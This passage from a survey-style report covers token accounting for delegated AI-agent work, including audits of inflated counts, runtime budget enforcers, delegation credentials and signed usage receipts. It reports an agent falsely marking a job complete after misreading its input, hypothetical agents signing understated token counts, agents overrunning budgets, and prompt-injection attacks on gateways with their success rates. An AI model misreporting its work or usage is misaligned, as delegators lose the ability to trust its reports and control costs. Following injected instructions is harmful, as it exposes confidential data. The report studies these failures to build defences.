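Hoque and colleagues tested CoIn, PALACE and the sequential test, and found that inflated counts can pass audits that rely on evidence from the audited party. These methods can still catch careless mistakes and crude exaggeration, but a delegator can't rely on a passed audit as proof of the count, especially when the provider knows how the audit works.

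### Detecting answers that are longer than they need to be

An accurate count can also include text that the customer did not need. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* presents a test to detect providers that secretly lengthen their models' answers. The auditor cannot know how long an answer would have been without interference, so the test examines how the service responds to a request for more.

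The auditor sends each question twice, in separate requests, once on its own and once with an instruction that encourages a longer answer. In a normal service, the instruction makes the answer much longer. If the provider has already lengthened the answer to the plain question, the instruction has less effect. The researchers traced this to the model's probability of stopping, which falls sharply with the first push towards a longer answer and only a little further with a second.

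A question gets one point if the second answer is at most about 60% longer than the first, and two points if it isn't longer. For example, if the plain answer has 100 tokens and the second has 150, the question gets one point. The auditor asks 20 questions and adds up the three highest scores. A total of three or more raises a warning, so two questions can be enough to trigger it.

The researchers checked this on four open models. With 20 questions, the test raised a warning 85.1% of the time, averaged over providers that lengthened anywhere from none to all of their answers. With 50 questions, the average was 94.4%. The average rate of false warnings was below 2% in each of three ordinary set-ups, but it reached 7.3% for one model whose system prompt was only an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

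They then tested 15 commercial services that offered GPT models, and seven triggered a warning. The researchers say the warnings do not show deliberate lengthening, because they had no access to the services' real configurations.

The warnings are also less certain because six of the seven services that received one scored exactly three, the lowest total that raises a warning. All four services that offered GPT-4o mini passed, while seven of the 11 that offered other models did not. The researchers had set the threshold using open models, so the warnings may partly reflect how newer GPT models respond to a request for more detail. Running the same questions through each model's official API would help show how much of the result comes from the models themselves.

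The method assumes that the customer can see every billed output token and that the provider counts them correctly. It therefore addresses a different problem from the sequential test, and a customer worried about both problems would need both methods. It would also be hard to apply to the document firm, whose summary has a 300-word limit, because most of the waste would be in drafts and intermediate steps that the investment firm never sees.

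### Agents that overrun an accurate meter

The studies above concern operators, the companies that run a model or gateway and report its token use. Two experiments from 2026 instead tested how well agents control their own token use when the count is accurate.

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on ten models a budget and a job far too large to finish within it by calling the model for every item. One job was to judge how well 2.6 million products matched customers' searches. The agents had to find a method that used less of the budget, such as writing a program or training a small model. Each run was limited to ten hours and 5 million tokens. Output tokens counted double, and cached input tokens counted as a tenth. The agents could check the remaining budget at any time and were told that the run would end when they reached either limit.

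Of 60 runs, 21 ended at the token limit, eight of them without delivering the required file of answers. Four of those eight were GPT 5.6 Sol runs. In one of that model's runs, a summary of its reasoning included the aim of "keeping an eye on the budget". The agent then launched a script that made one model call after another to label thousands of items, and it soon ran out of tokens. It had access to an accurate meter and, judging by the summary, meant to stay within the limit.

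The experiment allowed agents to spend the whole budget, and its jobs were meant to strain it, so the 21 runs don't show how often agents overrun on ordinary tasks. The eight missing files are better evidence of poor control, because the agents were explicitly told to deliver a file before the end.

Some agents instead stopped too early. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file and saw only the first 49 lines and a notice that the display had been cut off. It concluded that there were 49 items, answered those, and marked the job as complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left. To a delegator that looked only at token use, the agent would have seemed very efficient. The false claim of completion apparently came from a misreading, but a delegator would need to check the work whether the claim was mistaken or deliberate.

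Agents could avoid some overruns if they could predict them. Bai and colleagues found that, before starting a task, models underestimate how many tokens it will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimates improve during the task. They recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, web-style research questions, software repairs and warehouse management. They replayed each run to the model that produced it, one step at a time. At every step, the model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible.

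All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated on all four kinds of task. On successful software repairs, the actual remaining token use fell within the model's predicted range between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Although these warnings came late, stopping a run whenever the model labeled the task impossible would have cut the tokens used in failed runs by 28% to 64%. It would also have stopped some runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A delegate could send such a warning to its delegator before the budget ran out, but LDP's contract check does not provide for this.

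Ordinary software faults cause overruns too. The 63 incidents in *Token Budgets* come from public reports about 21 agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents. In 11 cases, several sub-agents drew on the same budget at the same time. The catalogue contains only overruns, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. The paper also notes that a usage count can go missing innocently. If a program cancels a response while the provider is still sending it, the final message with the usage figures may never arrive.

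Neither experiment tested whether an agent would report its past usage truthfully or admit to breaking a rule. *BAGEN* gave the model a summary of its usage so far, and in the experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues, the program that ran the agents counted usage. The results therefore concern control of usage and can't show how far a delegator should trust an agent's own account.

In the runs by Sonthalia and colleagues, the program that counted tokens also ended any run that reached the limit, which hurt performance. When the researchers repeated the 21 runs with the limit stated but not enforced, Claude Opus 5's average score at recognising AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

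## Runtime enforcement: measuring and stopping work as it happens

Unlike LDP's contract check, the program that ended those runs could refuse the agent's next call and count tokens without relying on the agent's own report. It could do both because it sat between the agent and the model. Runtime enforcement depends on putting the outside component, or enforcer, in the path of every model call and tool call. The enforcer can be a gateway or the software that runs the agent.

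Ye and Tan distinguish hard enforcement of this kind from soft enforcement, in which the prompt tells the agent how much budget remains and the agent is supposed to economize. They compared eight widely used agent frameworks. All eight can limit an agent's iterations and running time, and all at least partly support token limits. None ensures that the budgets agents pass to one another add up.

### One budgeted call

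A provider reports a call's token use only after the call has finished. An enforcer that relies on this figure can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time their monitor halted it.

The usual remedy is to set tokens aside before each call. Suppose the investment firm runs a gateway, and the document firm's agent uses it for every model call in the summary task. The gateway handles each call as follows:

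1. It estimates the input tokens from the text of the request and adds a safety margin.
2. It adds the longest output it will allow and reserves the total. If the total is more than the remaining balance, it refuses the call.
3. It writes the output limit into the request, so that the provider cuts the model off at that point.
4. It forwards the request.
5. It reads the actual usage from the provider's response.
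6. It charges the actual usage to the budget and releases the rest of the reservation.

The balance at any moment is

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

The table shows a 6,000-token budget across three calls. In the first, the agent sends the 4,000-token report and asks for a draft. In the second, it sends only the draft and asks for a shorter version. In the third, it tries to start again from the full report.

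| Event | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task begins | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Gateway reserves 5,100 for the draft | 0 | 5,100 | 900 |
| Provider reports 4,500; gateway releases 600 | 4,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Gateway reserves 1,100 for the shorter version | 4,500 | 1,100 | 400 |
| Provider reports 850; gateway releases 250 | 5,350 | 0 | 650 |
| Agent requests another 5,100; gateway refuses | 5,350 | 0 | 650 |

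*Agent libOS* (2026) describes how its runtime for LLM agents handles calls whose usage figure never arrives. The runtime releases the call's reservation if it is certain that the call never started. If the call may have started and there is no better measurement, the runtime charges the full reservation. This can overcharge a delegate, but it prevents the delegate from spending the same tokens twice.

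The weak point is the estimate, which is often far too high. *Token Budgets* measured its default estimator on 5,190 calls and found that it reserved 2.5 times the actual cost at the median and 6.2 times on average. At the median ratio, a call that needs 2,600 tokens would reserve 6,500, and the gateway would refuse it even if none of the budget had been spent. Counting the input with the provider's tokenizer brought the ratio close to 1, but added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

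Hidden reasoning can cause the opposite error, where a call uses more tokens than the gateway reserved. *Token Budgets* reports that the output limit doesn't cover the hidden reasoning tokens of several model families, including OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1. For these models, the paper recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit and reservations as a backup. Reasoning allowances were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten until someone tuned them.

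With ordinary models, the *Token Budgets* library never let spending exceed the limit in 382 live sessions. That result relies on usage figures that providers reported, so it has the same weakness as the gateway charges that matched the gateways' own reports. The enforcer can count calls itself. To measure token use, it doesn't need the delegate's reports, but it still relies on the provider's.

### Calls that run at the same time

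Reservations matter most when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose the document firm's agent splits a longer report into three parts and summarizes them in parallel, using 2,500 tokens for each. An enforcer without reservations admits all three calls, because none has finished and the balance is still 6,000 tokens at each check. Together the calls use 7,500. With reservations, the first two calls reduce the balance to 1,000, and the enforcer refuses the third.

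The check and the reservation have to be an indivisible operation. Otherwise two calls can both read a balance of 6,000 before either reservation appears.

*Token Budgets* tested this failure by having several sub-agents draw on one budget. A program without protection overspent in all 30 runs. Three protected versions, including a simple counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 runs each. The paper's library is written in the programming language Rust, whose compiler can reject code that uses a budget again after handing it to another agent. The library's advantage over the locked counter is therefore that it protects against a programmer forgetting the lock. For a single agent, a four-line counter prevented overspending equally well.

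The same problem occurs if an organisation runs several gateways. Two gateways with separate copies of a 6,000-token balance can approve 12,000 tokens between them. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires every component that can spend from a budget to use one shared record. Where that isn't possible, the operator must either restrict the budget to one component or state that the limit applies to each component separately.

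### Dividing a budget among several agents

An agent that delegates part of its task also has to pass on part of its budget. It can do this by writing a spending limit into a signed credential. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each agent that delegates a task adds a signed block to the credential. The block can reduce the permissions and the spending limit but can't increase them. In the paper's example, a user's system gives an orchestrator a limit of 500 cents, and the orchestrator gives a research agent a limit of 100 cents. The research agent presents the credential to a search tool, which checks the signatures and permissions.

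This limit applies to each credential separately, not to their total. The orchestrator could issue six credentials worth 100 cents each, and all of them would pass because each is under 500 cents, although together they authorize 600. Even a single 100-cent credential doesn't limit total spending, because it doesn't show the tool that receives it how much the agent has already spent elsewhere.

Prakash acknowledges that the protocol leaves total spending to the platform that runs the agents. The revised draft of August 2026, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026), adds that software "MUST NOT present ceiling verification as spend enforcement". It also bans the budget test that the first version placed in the credential, which compared the limit with a budget figure available during verification. A verifier could make that test pass every time by supplying a suitable figure. The verifier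 now compares each limit directly with the nearest one above it in the chain.

The credential is better at limiting delegation depth. The verifier counts the signed delegation blocks and rejects a chain that is too long. Prakash made 600 attempts to break the protocol's rules, 100 of them by delegating too deeply, and the software rejected them all. None of the six kinds of attack tested the combined spending of several credentials. The depth limit misses any subcontractor that a delegate leaves out of the chain, as does a count of LDP's lineage chain.

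Schrock's proposal adds the missing balance. When the orchestrator grants another agent 100 cents, the shared record deducts them from the orchestrator's own budget. After five such grants the budget is empty, and the record rejects a sixth. Schrock calls a signed limit without a shared record "replayable budget metadata". *Agent libOS* gets a similar result by charging each agent's use to every agent above it, so any sub-agent's spending reduces the orchestrator's balance.

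Ye and Tan apply the same principle to whole contracts. If an orchestrator has a budget *B* and gives its workers budgets *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, then

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*

They suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the budget *B* for coordination and unexpected token use. When a worker finishes under budget, its unused tokens return to a pool for the other workers.

They tested the rule on 50 research topics, with three agents that gathered material, analyzed it and wrote a report. The allocations never added up to more than the total of 100,000 tokens. The software checks this sum when it hands out the budgets, so the result shows only that the check works. Agents could still exceed their shares, as did the agent in this experiment that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000.

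In another of the paper's experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. Pairs with a contract had up to three rounds, a 50,000-token budget and regular updates on how much they had used. Pairs without one had up to six rounds and no token limit. Pairs with contracts used 90% fewer tokens on average (3,461 compared with 34,606), and the variance was 525 times lower. The success rate was 52.9% with contracts and 60.0% without, a difference that chance could explain.

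The token limit can't have stopped any of these runs. Given the mean and variance that Ye and Tan report, no pair with a contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the lower cap on rounds, a cap on model calls and the budget information in the prompts. This is good evidence that limiting loops saves money, but little evidence about enforcing a token budget.

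### Which constraints a monitor can enforce

A result from computer security explains why some parts of a delegation contract suit runtime enforcement and others don't. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that track a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can use only information about the steps so far, not about future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

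Write *P*(σ) for "the execution σ obeys the rule". Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

- The rule judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with other possible executions.
- Once a partial execution τ breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it: if *P*(τ) is false, then *P*(τσ) is false for every σ.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps: if *P*(σ) is false, then *P* is already false for some finite opening part of σ.

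Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. A token budget is a safety property because a violation happens at a particular call and can't be undone. Token use only goes up, so a task that has passed its 6,000-token limit can't return below it. Schneider's example is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. An investment firm could use a similar rule to stop a delegate from contacting outsiders after it opens confidential notes.

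The requirement to include revenue figures fails the second condition, because a delegate that hasn't written them yet may still write them later. A monitor can hold back a summary that lacks the figures, but it can't make the delegate produce them. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a payment. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

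Information flow fails the first condition. Whether a summary reveals something from the confidential notes depends partly on what the summary would have contained if the notes had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside messages, but this also blocks harmless messages.

Deadlines meet all three conditions, but a monitor still can't enforce them because time keeps passing after it stops the delegate. To handle such cases, *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The distinction also applies to token use, since the enforcer can prevent a call from starting but, without an output limit, can only observe how many tokens the call uses.

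The table applies these results to the example contract. It assumes that the enforcer sees every call.

| Constraint | What the enforcer can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 tokens | Refuse a call that doesn't fit the balance | Correct a provider's false count |
| $0.05 | The same, using the provider's prices | Correct a false count or a wrong price |
| No outside tools | Block the tool call | Judge how the delegate uses permitted tools |
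| Delegation depth of 2 | Refuse to pass the task on again | See a subcontractor hired by other means |
| Deadline of 18:00 UTC | Refuse calls after 18:00 | Make the result arrive in time |
| Revenue figures included | Hold back a summary without them | Make the delegate write them |
| No retention of data | Block transfers to outside storage | Erase copies on machines it doesn't control |

Unnecessary work is missing from the table because the enforcer sees it as ordinary calls within the budget.

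### Testing limits on tools and delegation

The client couldn't tell from the summary whether the agents followed the ban on outside tools, but a broker between the agents and their tools can enforce it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) designed such a broker in *Delegation Without Trust*, assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new credential that covers only the smaller task and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the credential without consulting a model.

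Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a system they built to represent common practice, in which all agents share one broad credential and the model decides what is allowed. They tried four attacks: tricking an agent into misusing its legitimate permissions, reusing a stolen credential, gaining extra permissions, and taking over a sub-agent. All four worked against the shared-credential system, but the broker blocked them. It also rejected all 200,000 forged credentials.

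They then simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent with the shared credential could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform only the actions its task required, an average of 1.5. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

These results support the design, but the tests didn't use a live model, and the simulated tasks were simple pairs of tools and resources. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their broker doesn't count tokens, so a delegate could stay within its permissions and still exhaust the budget.

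*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines permissions with running totals. A gateway holds a signed authorization envelope that lists what the agents in a session may do and sets six ceilings, including delegation depth, compute cost and the number of irreversible actions. A sub-agent's totals start at what its parent has already consumed. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do never increases from one delegation to the next. The proof compares each agent with its parent, so it doesn't by itself limit what several sub-agents at the same level can do together.

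The gateway also records earlier actions and checks new ones against them. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to send email, but not to do both in one session. Like a token reservation, this check works only if the gateway evaluates actions one at a time.

Muruaga ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, and the software made the expected decision in every one. The more informative tests used public benchmarks of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. On one benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair of actions from the gateway's list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded, so the protection depends on how complete the list is.

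The gateway did worse against attacks that need only one permitted action. Of 510 such attempts to do direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list. In the investment firm's case, a delegate with permission to search the web could put a sentence from the confidential notes into a search query. Blocking that would require checking the content of each query as well as the type of action.

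### Refused work and outages

Strict enforcement also blocks legitimate work. Muruaga measured how often an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed its users' tasks in 949 task-attack combinations. The completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated approvals. Ye and Tan found a similar trade-off with time and reasoning limits. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds solved 86%, while the same model with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds solved 70%.

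Stopping a task partway through can be worse than letting it overrun. If the document firm's agent has used 5,350 tokens and needs 700 more to finish, a strict limit of 6,000 leaves the investment firm with a bill and no usable summary. The gateway could reduce this risk by reserving enough tokens for a final answer or by requesting an extension from the investment firm.

The enforcer is also a new point of failure. If Muruaga's gateway can't reach the store where it records its decisions, it denies every action. This prevents unrecorded actions, but it also means an outage in the store halts all the agents. Schrock makes a similar choice and charges the budget when the outcome of an action is unclear, because losing some availability is safer than letting an agent spend the same money twice. A crash can also leave tokens reserved for calls that will never finish, so the operator needs a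 procedure for settling those reservations.

Speed is a smaller concern. Muruaga's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle laptop, not counting network delays. A compromised enforcer would be more serious, because an attacker who controls it can approve any call and alter the balance. Muruaga assumes that this doesn't happen, as do Dantuluri and Sundi.

### Calls the enforcer never sees

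Schneider's result depends on conditions that are hard to meet between organisations. The monitor must see every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be safe from tampering by it. An investment firm can arrange this for agents on its own machines, but the document firm's agent runs elsewhere, and the document firm may have its own account with a model provider.

Suppose the agent uses 5,900 tokens through the investment firm's gateway and another 2,300 through the document firm's account. The gateway's record is accurate, and the task appears to be within budget, but it has used 8,200 tokens. Like the lengths of the report and the summary, the gateway's record gives the client only a minimum for the tokens used.

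One solution is for the investment firm to run the document firm's agent on its own machines and block all network connections except those through the gateway. It can then see every outside call, prevent the agent from hiring subcontractors, and delete the agent's storage when the task ends. But the document firm has to hand over its software and prompts, which may be what it sells. If the agent also needs a private database or model on the document firm's servers, the gateway has to allow that connection, and the investment firm can't see how much work those servers do or what data they keep.

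Another solution leaves the agent where it is but requires it to make every model call through the investment firm's gateway. The document firm keeps its software private, and the investment firm gets a record of each call. The investment firm can forbid other model accounts in its contract, but it can't observe whether the document firm uses one or runs an open model on its own hardware.

This arrangement can still protect the investment firm's money if the firm pays only for model calls made through its gateway, leaving the document firm to pay for any others. A provider key with a spending limit can do the same. That may be enough if the investment firm set the 6,000-token budget to control its costs. But as with a flat fee, the document firm could still send confidential notes to another model at its own expense.

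## Signed receipts: what a signature proves and what it does not

An investment firm that can't put a gateway in the path of every model call can still ask for signed receipts for those calls from the document firm, its gateway and the provider.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact contents of the receipt, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the receipt. If someone changes even one digit of the receipt, the check fails.

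### The fields of a receipt

Such receipts have no agreed format. The table combines fields from several 2026 designs into one receipt for the model call in which the document firm's agent drafts the summary.

| Field | Example | Dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Task and call identifiers | Task 118, call 1 | Which piece of work the charge is for |
| Parties | The document firm's agent, for the investment firm | Who did the work, and for whom |
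| Provider and model | The model's name and version | Which model the signer claimed to use |
| Tokens by type | 4,000 input, 100 reasoning, 400 output | Which rate applies to which tokens |
| Source of the count | Provider-reported | Whether the signer counted, copied or estimated |
| Price version | A hash of the price list | Which prices the parties had agreed |
| Time | 15 March 2026, 17:32 UTC | Whether the call came before the deadline or a price change |
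| Hash of the result | A fingerprint of the draft | Whether the receipt belongs to this text |
| Link to the delegation | The contract's identifier | Who authorized the work |
| Signature | 64 bytes | Who issued the receipt, and whether anyone altered it |

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a usage record with many of these fields, including the full chain of agents a task passed through. The label for the source of the count comes from *Verifiable Usage Accounting for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), which also lists separate counts for cached and reasoning tokens. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) puts a hash of the agreed price list in the record, so a later price change can't alter what an earlier call should have cost.

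The result hash needs exact rules about what goes into it. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) gives the example of the word "hello", which has a different hash if the software includes the quotation marks. Without a shared rule, two honest firms could disagree about whether a receipt matched a summary. A hash also doesn't hide text that an outsider can guess. A competitor that obtained a receipt with a hash of the request could hash likely requests, such as one to summarize a particular company's report, until one matched.

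### A valid signature on a false count

The signature on a receipt lets a client check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether its count is true or whether other receipts are missing.

The Agent Identity Protocol, which sets signed spending limits for agents, also lets an agent sign a completion record when it finishes. In Prakash's example, a temporary search agent with a limit of 10 cents signs a record of 1,200 tokens and a cost of $0.03. Suppose the agent actually used 4,800 tokens, which cost $0.12 at the same average price and put it over the limit. It could still sign a record of 1,200 tokens and $0.03. The delegator's software would check the signature against the agent's public key and accept it, because the agent did sign those figures. If an intermediary corrected the count to 4,800, the check would fail.

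The delegator can check the result hash in a real record by hashing the result it received. The hash in Prakash's example is presumably a placeholder, since it starts with the same six characters as the hash of an empty text. The delegator can't check the token count this way because it has nothing to compare it with. Prakash acknowledges that a dishonest agent can misstate its cost and that the cryptography alone won't reveal it. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's impossibility result also covers signed messages.

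A signature identifies the issuer only if nobody else holds the private key. In the Agent Identity Protocol, an agent that starts a temporary helper generates the helper's keys. The helper's signature doesn't show whether the parent kept a copy of the private key, so a client should treat a record signed by the helper as a statement by the parent too.

### Who signs, and what the signer saw

By default, only the agent that did the work signs a completion record. The delegator can countersign after checking the result, or a third party such as an audit service can add its own signed statement.

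The value of a second signature depends on what the second signer could observe. The investment firm has the summary, so it can confirm that the summary arrived, but it can't confirm the token count, which it knows only from the record it is countersigning. Similarly, in xkumakichi's draft, a caller's countersignature means that the caller accepts the record as describing a task it delegated. It doesn't mean that the caller saw the result or checked how long the work took, and it doesn't rule out collusion between the two signers.

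These signatures add little overhead. In Prakash's Python version, a credential takes 444 bytes before any delegation and 2,196 bytes after five. Across the Python and Rust versions, each delegation adds roughly 340 to 380 bytes. In ten runs of a two-agent workflow with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of 2.7 seconds, or less than 0.1%. That includes creating, delegating and verifying the credential, but not writing a completion record, whose extra signature would probably add less than a millisecond.

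InterSAGE keeps the signing key in a component separate from the agent, which Zou and colleagues call the kernel, and the kernel signs on the agent's behalf. An attacker who takes over the agent through a malicious prompt can't steal the key or rewrite the log of earlier actions. But the usage record has no field for the source of the token count. A dishonest agent can get a false count signed if the kernel takes the number from the agent, but not if the kernel reads it from the provider's response.

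Zou and colleagues suggest using the signed usage records as verifiable invoices. A client could verify who issued such an invoice, but not that the amount was right. InterSAGE is also still a design and leaves benchmarks to later papers.

In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), the provider or gateway that returns the model's answer hashes the client's request and the complete response, then signs the two hashes together. The response includes the usage figures, so the signature covers them. If a provider signs its responses, a gateway can't raise the token count and pass the altered response off as the provider's original.

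Responses often arrive as a stream of small pieces, with the usage figures at the end. AEX links the pieces in a chain. If *H*ᵢ is a hash of piece *i* and its position, the value of the chain after that piece is

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*ᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining the two values before hashing. The chain starts from the hash of the request, and the signer signs its final value. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value. If the stream breaks off early, the signature never arrives, so the client can detect that it has no signed usage figure.

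Gateways sometimes have good reasons to change a request or response, and AEX lets a trusted gateway sign a receipt for each change. These receipts would partly help customers of the gateways that reported thousands of extra input tokens in Wu and colleagues' study. If a gateway signed a receipt for adding its own instructions, the customer would know that the request had changed. But the receipt identifies the versions before and after only by their hashes, so it wouldn't show what had changed. If the gateway also signed for rewriting the response, the customer would know who had changed it, but not whether the change affected the usage figures.

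Guan tested AEX with a simulated provider. Checking a signed response took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the set-up. Guan concedes that AEX doesn't help if the signer is dishonest.

Wang and Tian designed a gateway for clients that don't trust its operator. The operator still manages accounts, quotas and stored records, but the program that reads the traffic runs in a trusted execution environment. The client checks the attestation and sends a contract that lists the permitted providers, models and prices. The contract can also set conditions, such as allowing provider B only after provider A has timed out.

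When the response is complete, the protected program signs a close-out record. It lists every provider the gateway tried, the usage the successful provider reported, the charge at the agreed prices and a hash of the response. If the provider sent no usage figures, the program issues no record of a charge.

The operator of such a gateway can't inflate the usage figures unnoticed, which removes one possible explanation for surpluses like those Wu and colleagues measured. But the usage count still comes from the provider. Wang and Tian guarantee that the record contains the usage their program observed and the correct charge for it, and they explicitly exclude the provider's measurement from that guarantee.

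In tests on a single computer without the protective hardware, the design added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time, compared with an ordinary gateway, when handling one request at a time. In the same tests, peak throughput fell from 13,500 to 10,650 requests per second, and 95% of records took 1,748 bytes or less. A prototype on Amazon's protected hardware completed 30 live requests with a median time of 3.3 to 3.4 seconds, depending on how many ran at once. Most of that time was spent waiting for the model.

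| Design | Who signs the count | Where the count comes from | What the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Protocol | The agent that did the work | The agent | The agent |
| InterSAGE | A protected component that holds the agent's key | The record has no field for this | The component and its source |
| AEX | The provider or a gateway | The signed response | The signer |
| Attested gateway | A protected program in the gateway | The provider | The provider, the program and the hardware |

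To enforce a token limit, the investment firm would do best to rely on the provider's signature, because the firm is worried about understated usage and a provider that charges by the token gains by overstating it. The document firm can't change a count that the provider has signed, but it can withhold some of the receipts.

### Missing, duplicated and replayed receipts

Suppose the provider signs an accurate receipt for every call. The document firm's agent makes three calls, which use 4,500, 1,400 and 2,300 tokens. The firm forwards the first two receipts and withholds the third. Both forwarded receipts pass every check and add up to 5,900 tokens, which is within the budget, although the task used 8,200.

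Numbering the receipts exposes some omissions. An example record from Zhang and colleagues has sequence number 38 and a hash of the previous record. A client that received records 37 and 39 would know one was missing. But it wouldn't notice if the document firm held back the last record, or made the third call through another account with its own numbering. InterSAGE links the entries in its log of agents' actions in the same way, but its usage records have neither a sequence number nor a link.

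A shared log makes it harder to remove a record. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) requires each log entry to contain a trusted timestamp and the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who has seen an entry can then detect its removal. But an action that the agent never logged leaves no gap in the log, so this check cannot detect it.

A client can detect every omission only if it knows how many receipts to expect. The document firm knows this for its own calls. If it sends a request through Wang and Tian's gateway and no close-out record arrives, it treats the result as unconfirmed. The investment firm doesn't know how many calls the document firm made, and Wang and Tian don't claim that their records form a complete log. The investment firm could get the total from the provider's bill if it had access to it.

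The document firm could also use a genuine receipt twice, either to charge the investment firm twice for one call or to charge two clients for the same call. A client can catch a repeated charge by keeping a list of the receipts it has accepted. The signed part of the receipt has to identify the client's task to stop the document firm from charging two clients for the same call. If the provider signs the receipt, the document firm therefore has to send the task's identifier with the call.

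Duplicate receipts can also arise when no one is cheating. For example, a gateway and a provider might both sign receipts for the same call, and a client that added them up would count its tokens twice. xkumakichi recommends rejecting any receipt whose signature the client has seen before, but notes that two separate calls produce identical signatures if they have the same input, output, duration and finishing time to the millisecond. The client would then discard a receipt for real work.

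A replayed receipt is an old one that someone presents as evidence of new work. If the document firm had summarized the same quarterly report for another client last month, it could send the old summary with the old receipt. The result hash would match because the text is the same. The usual defence is a nonce, a random number that the client sends with the task and the signer must include in the receipt. The old receipt would have the wrong nonce or none. AEX makes nonces optional, though Guan recommends them when the client needs to know that a response is fresh. In Wang and Tian's design, the client gives every request its own identifier and accepts only one close-out record for each.

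### The problem of who signs first

If both firms sign a receipt, neither can later deny having accepted it, but one of them has to sign first. If the document firm hands over the summary first, the investment firm can keep it and refuse to countersign. If the investment firm signs first, it may never get the summary.

Adding more messages doesn't solve the problem. In any exchange with a fixed number of messages, the sender of the last one has already received everything it will get, so it can withhold that message if the other side still needs it. If the other side doesn't need it, the two firms can drop it, and the same problem arises with the message before. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party.

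The receipt designs leave this limit in place. In xkumakichi's draft, the agent asks the caller to countersign the receipt and publishes it with only its own signature if the caller declines. xkumakichi advises giving such a receipt a different weight from a countersigned one. It is hard to say how much less it should count, because the agent may have invented the call or the caller may have refused to acknowledge a real one. Wang and Tian's gateway sends the response before the signed record, so a client can receive the whole text without the record. Wang and Tian exclude fair exchange from their guarantees.

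A third party can hold what each side owes the other and release both together. In *VCAP* (Stone, 2026), a proposal for agent marketplaces, the marketplace holds the payment in escrow while the delivered work is verified automatically. For the quarterly report, the marketplace could check the word count and the revenue figures before paying the document firm. It could not check the number of tokens any better than the investment firm could, so escrow can make the exchange fair without ensuring that the receipt is accurate.

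### Uses of a false receipt

A signed receipt ties the signer to the count it reports, even if that count is false. The search agent that signed for 1,200 tokens can't later claim it reported 4,800, unless it can show that someone else had its key. The signature also protects honest delegates, because a client can't forge a receipt in a delegate's name.

A false receipt becomes more useful when another record contradicts it. If the provider's log shows 4,800 tokens for the same call, the delegator can compare the log with the agent's signed statement. The conflict doesn't show which figure is right, since the provider could be wrong, but because of the signature, the agent can't deny reporting its figure by saying that the delegator altered the message.

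A signer's own receipts can contradict each other. Suppose the document firm signs a receipt for 5,900 tokens for the investment firm, and another for 8,200 tokens for a partner that reimburses its model costs. If both receipts carry the same task identifier and are labeled as covering the whole task, at least one is false. The two recipients can prove this without the provider's records, but they have to compare their receipts.

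Signed receipts can also protect an honest document firm from blame when its gateway adds thousands of tokens to each call. If the gateway signs its usage reports, the document firm can show that it passed the figures on unchanged, and the two firms can raise the extra tokens with the gateway's operator.

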